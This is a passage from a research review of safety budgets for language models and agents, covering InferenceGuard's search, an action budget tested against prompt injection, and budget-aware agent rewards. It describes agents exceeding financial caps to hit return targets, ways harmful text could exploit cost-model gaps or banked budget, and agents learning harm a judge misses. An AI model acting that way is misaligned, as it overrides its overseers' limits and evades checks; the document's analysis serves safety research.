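Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply Sauté's construction to text. The parts correspond as follows:

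- The state is the prompt and the text so far.
- The action is the next token, which the program adds to the end of the text.
- The reward is zero until the response is complete, when a learned reward model scores how helpful it is.
- The safety cost comes from a second learned model, which scores partial responses for harm.

The remaining budget z starts at B = 10 and follows Sauté's update rule. If three successive sentences have costs of 0, 4 and 7, then without discounting z goes from 10 to 10, 6 and −1, and the third sentence takes the response over budget. Once z reaches zero or less, a fixed penalty replaces the helpfulness score. Ji and colleagues use the same discount, 0.999, for both reward and cost. This makes little difference over their 128-token responses, because harm at the end still uses 88 per cent of the budget it would have used at the start.

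Text has an advantage over a robot's movements because a program can write several continuations, measure how much of the safety budget each would use, and discard the bad ones before anyone reads them. Unlike McMahan and Zhu's planner, it therefore doesn't have to account for an action's worst possible outcome.

### How the search works

Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches over its possible responses:

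1. The language model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The program scores each continuation for helpfulness if z is still above zero, and otherwise gives it the penalty.
3. If every continuation is over budget, the model tries once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed attempts had in the same positions.
4. The program keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them in the same way until the response is complete.

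If the second attempt also fails, the search continues with over-budget text and can return an unsafe response. A designer could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal instead, provided the cost model gives the refusal a low cost.

In this basic version, z affects the score only when it reaches zero. A continuation with 1 unit of budget left gets the same score as an equally helpful one with 9 units left, although the first may have no acceptable ending. The robot has the same problem when it has enough budget to enter the tunnel but not enough to get back out.

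A second version adds a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that receives z and the language model's internal state. The critic predicts how helpful the finished response will be and the probability that it will stay within budget. If that probability is one half or less, the continuation gets the penalty.

The critic learns from five responses by the original model to each training prompt, so it predicts how that model would usually continue. Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget instead shows whether any safe continuation exists. The critic may reject a text that could still end safely if the original model seldom ends it that way, and it accepts a text with a 51 per cent chance of a safe ending.

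The language model never receives z and generates text as before. Only the search and the critic use the budget. InferenceGuard therefore resembles a Sauté agent only if one counts the model and the search together as the agent.

### Safety rates

Ji and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that includes requests for help with cyberattacks and drug use, with 37,400 training and 3,400 test examples. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total cost is at most 10.

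The table compares InferenceGuard with two simpler searches. Best-of-N generates 200 complete responses and keeps one, while beam search works in blocks of 32 tokens with 128 continuations. Each search has a version that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score ("Lagrangian") and a version that tracks z.

| Method | Alpaca: reward / safety rate | Beaver: reward / safety rate |
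|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.15 / 29.5% | 5.83 / 75.9% |
| Best-of-N, Lagrangian | 5.25 / 54.2% | 6.61 / 85.8% |
| Best-of-N with z | 7.51 / 60.1% | 9.01 / 97.8% |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 6.58 / 50.2% | 8.63 / 87.4% |
| Beam search with z | 8.29 / 58.9% | 10.31 / 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 / 88.1% | 10.26 / 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 / 91.0% | 10.27 / 100% |

Tracking z raised both reward and safety in all four comparisons with a Lagrangian version. Ji and colleagues explain that the Lagrangian score keeps lowering the cost of responses that are already safe, which wastes reward. However, these comparisons fixed the multiplier at 5, and tuning it separately for each model might have improved the Lagrangian results.

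On Alpaca, the budget accounts for only part of InferenceGuard's safety gain. Adding the budget, z, to beam search raised the safety rate by about 9 points, and InferenceGuard without the critic scored another 29 points higher. The main difference between those two methods seems to be InferenceGuard's second attempt, since Ji and colleagues say that ordinary beam search doesn't take its previous mistakes into account.

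They also tried tracking z in two methods that choose one token at a time, but it didn't help. In these methods, z doesn't affect the choice until it reaches zero, and by then they can't go back and change earlier tokens.

The search is slow. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard took 65 seconds per response without the critic and 71 with it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

### What the guarantee assumes about the cost model

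Ji and colleagues extend Sauté's almost-sure guarantee to text, again with an infinite penalty. They also prove that a policy can use the language model's internal state instead of the text, assuming that this state determines the same costs and next steps.

InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a limited number of samples, so the theorem does not cover it. About 9 per cent of its Alpaca responses went over budget even with the critic. The perfect score on Beaver is stronger evidence, but if the test covered all 3,400 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.09 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

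The theory also requires costs that are never negative. Ji and colleagues call this natural for language models, yet many of the average costs they report are below zero, including −2.94 for InferenceGuard with the critic on Beaver. If the program subtracts negative scores from z unchanged, harmless text adds to the budget, so a response could open with several harmless sentences and then use the extra budget on harmful ones.

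The reported averages are also hard to interpret because they seem inconsistent with the reported totals. Alpaca without search has an average cost of 1.33, although 70 per cent of its responses exceed a total of 10. If both figures described the same total, the other 30 per cent would need an average below −18.9. The average is more likely a different measurement, such as a single score for each response.

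The same cost model guides the search and judges the result, so a high safety rate shows that the search found answers the cost model rates as safe, which a human reader may not. ARGS, another method in the comparison, reached a safety rate of 98.4 per cent on Beaver when the cost model guided it, but its reward was only 0.01 and its sample answers are strings of broken phrases. The cost model evidently gives low costs to almost meaningless text, so it could also miss harm in a form it has not learned to recognise. Ji and colleagues leave for future work prompts that are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

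### A budget for an agent's actions

A language-model agent can also do harm through the tools it uses, for example by sending private data to a stranger. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent one safety budget of 20 for a whole task, and an outside program deducts an amount for each action.

The program first applies fixed rules to calculate how much of the budget each action uses. A simple search or file reading uses 0.4, so fifty of them fit in the budget. Sending an internal message without personal data uses 10.8, so the agent can do it only once. Sending the same message outside the company would use about 39, more than the whole budget. Pan and colleagues then combine the rule-based figure with a risk score from another language model.

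Before allowing an action, the program samples 200 possible outputs and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5 per cent of their costs. If the result is more than z, it rejects the action and requests another. After about three failed attempts, it returns a fixed safe response and ends the task, a kind of fallback InferenceGuard lacks.

Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into what the agent reads. Averaged over four language models, the method cut the success rate of attacks placed directly in the user's prompt from 77 to 45 per cent, and that of attacks hidden in other material from 49 to 30 per cent. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the budget check and 81 per cent without it.

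Because that last comparison removes the check altogether, it shows that blocking risky actions helps, but not that one shared budget works better than a separate limit for each action. The check also raises false alarms. On another benchmark, with GPT-4o, the method flagged 37 per cent of harmless cases as risky, although the five competing defences flagged more.

In Pan and colleagues' equations, the agent's choice depends on its accumulated cost, but in their experiments they gave the agent the same instructions as the competing methods whenever it was within budget. The language model apparently wasn't told how much of its budget was left, so the results can't show whether it would have planned around the limit with that information.

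### Agents told their remaining budget in words

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tell the agent how much budget it has left. After each turn, the program subtracts the cost from the remaining budget, z, and writes the total and remaining budgets into the next observation in ordinary language. The costs are turns, API calls or tokens (including reasoning tokens), none of which is a safety cost.

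The agents were trained from two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid world described in text. Each policy handled one environment and one kind of cost, but the size of the budget varied from episode to episode during training.

The task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways to make it depend on the budget. One, Trunc, ends the episode at the limit, much as Sun and colleagues do. The table shows the values that four others give to an episode that ends within budget and to one that exceeds it by 50 per cent. Dual adjusts part of its penalty during training according to how often the agent exceeds the budget, so its values are given as ranges.

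| Reward rule | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 |

Sigmoid-Gate and Dual give the agent a higher reward for exceeding the budget and succeeding than for staying within it and failing. That ranking may be reasonable for computing time, but it is wrong for a strict safety limit. Of the four, only Gate-Neg ranks every episode within budget above every episode that exceeds it, as a large Sauté penalty would.

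Telling an agent its budget did not ensure that it complied. With a limit of 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved only 19 per cent. Agents trained on task success alone also often overspent, even though they saw the same budget messages. Sootla and colleagues had observed similar behaviour in their double-pendulum agent without a penalty.

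With the better reward rules, agents completed more tasks within budget and exceeded the budget less often. They generally used more turns and tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 API calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per turn whatever the budget. When the budget limited API calls instead, the number of calls was less flexible and depended mostly on the difficulty of the task.

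The improvements carried over to budgets not seen in training. For turns and API calls on AppWorld, the tests included budgets between and beyond the training values, while for tokens they included only budgets in between. Policies trained with turn budgets also did better than the untrained models on harder AppWorld tasks with new apps and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training.

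No rule was best at everything. Gate-Neg generally had the highest share of episodes within budget, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best rule at each budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's harsher penalty makes an agent hesitate near the limit. Dual averaged 2.9 points below the best rule, and plain Gate 3.3. Trunc did worse than Gate, at 7.6 points below, perhaps because its agents never learned from what happens after the limit.

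Like Sauté's flat penalty, Gate and Gate-Neg give an overspent agent no reason to limit further spending. But when agents trained with these rules went over budget, they usually did so by less than agents trained with most of the other rules. Lamb and colleagues compare whole attempts at the same task, so if one attempt succeeds within budget, training discourages every action in an overspent one, including the late ones. This is mildly reassuring about flat penalties, but an agent also saves turns and tokens by finishing its task, and finishing may not limit harm in the same way.

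Most comparisons used a single training run. No policy stayed within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. Their prompts also included advice, such as combining several actions in one turn. Lamb and colleagues did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so it is unclear how much the running figure for z contributed. An agent with a turn budget could work out this figure from the total by counting its own turns.

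To spend its budget well, an agent that sees z must still estimate how much it will need later. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, upper and lower bounds on the resources they would still use. The correlation between how well agents did the tasks and how well they made these predictions was only about 0.35. These budgets also covered resources rather than harm.

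### An allowance of harm

A limited search found no experiment from 2026 that gives a language-model agent an explicit allowance of harm or rule violations and tells it how much is left. The closest work either uses the word "budget" for something else or counts violations without allowing any.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) is an example of the first kind. It trains a model to answer questions about images under two limits, one on how often it helps with harmful requests and one on how often it refuses harmless ones. Both limits apply to expected values and are enforced with Lagrange multipliers, so the model has no running budget to observe or spend.

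*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) counts rule violations by agents in simulated economies. Across eight models, violation rates ranged from 10.1 to 29.5 per cent even when nobody asked for a violation. In one case, every model refused a direct request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it when given only a target for financial returns. An agent may therefore break a rule to reach its goal even if it would refuse a request to break it, and it might also exceed a stated allowance of zero.

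The results on turns and tokens can't show how an agent would respond to being allowed some safety violations. A program can count turns exactly, but somebody has to judge whether an action was harmful, and an agent trained to reduce its recorded violations might learn to do harm that the judge misses. Safety training also gives an agent reasons to avoid harm, whereas it has no reason to avoid using a turn. If told that three violations remained, the agent might ignore the allowance, treat it as a ceiling, or take it as permission and do more harm. A researcher could test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with no stated allowance, an allowance of zero and an allowance of three, and comparing the number of violations.
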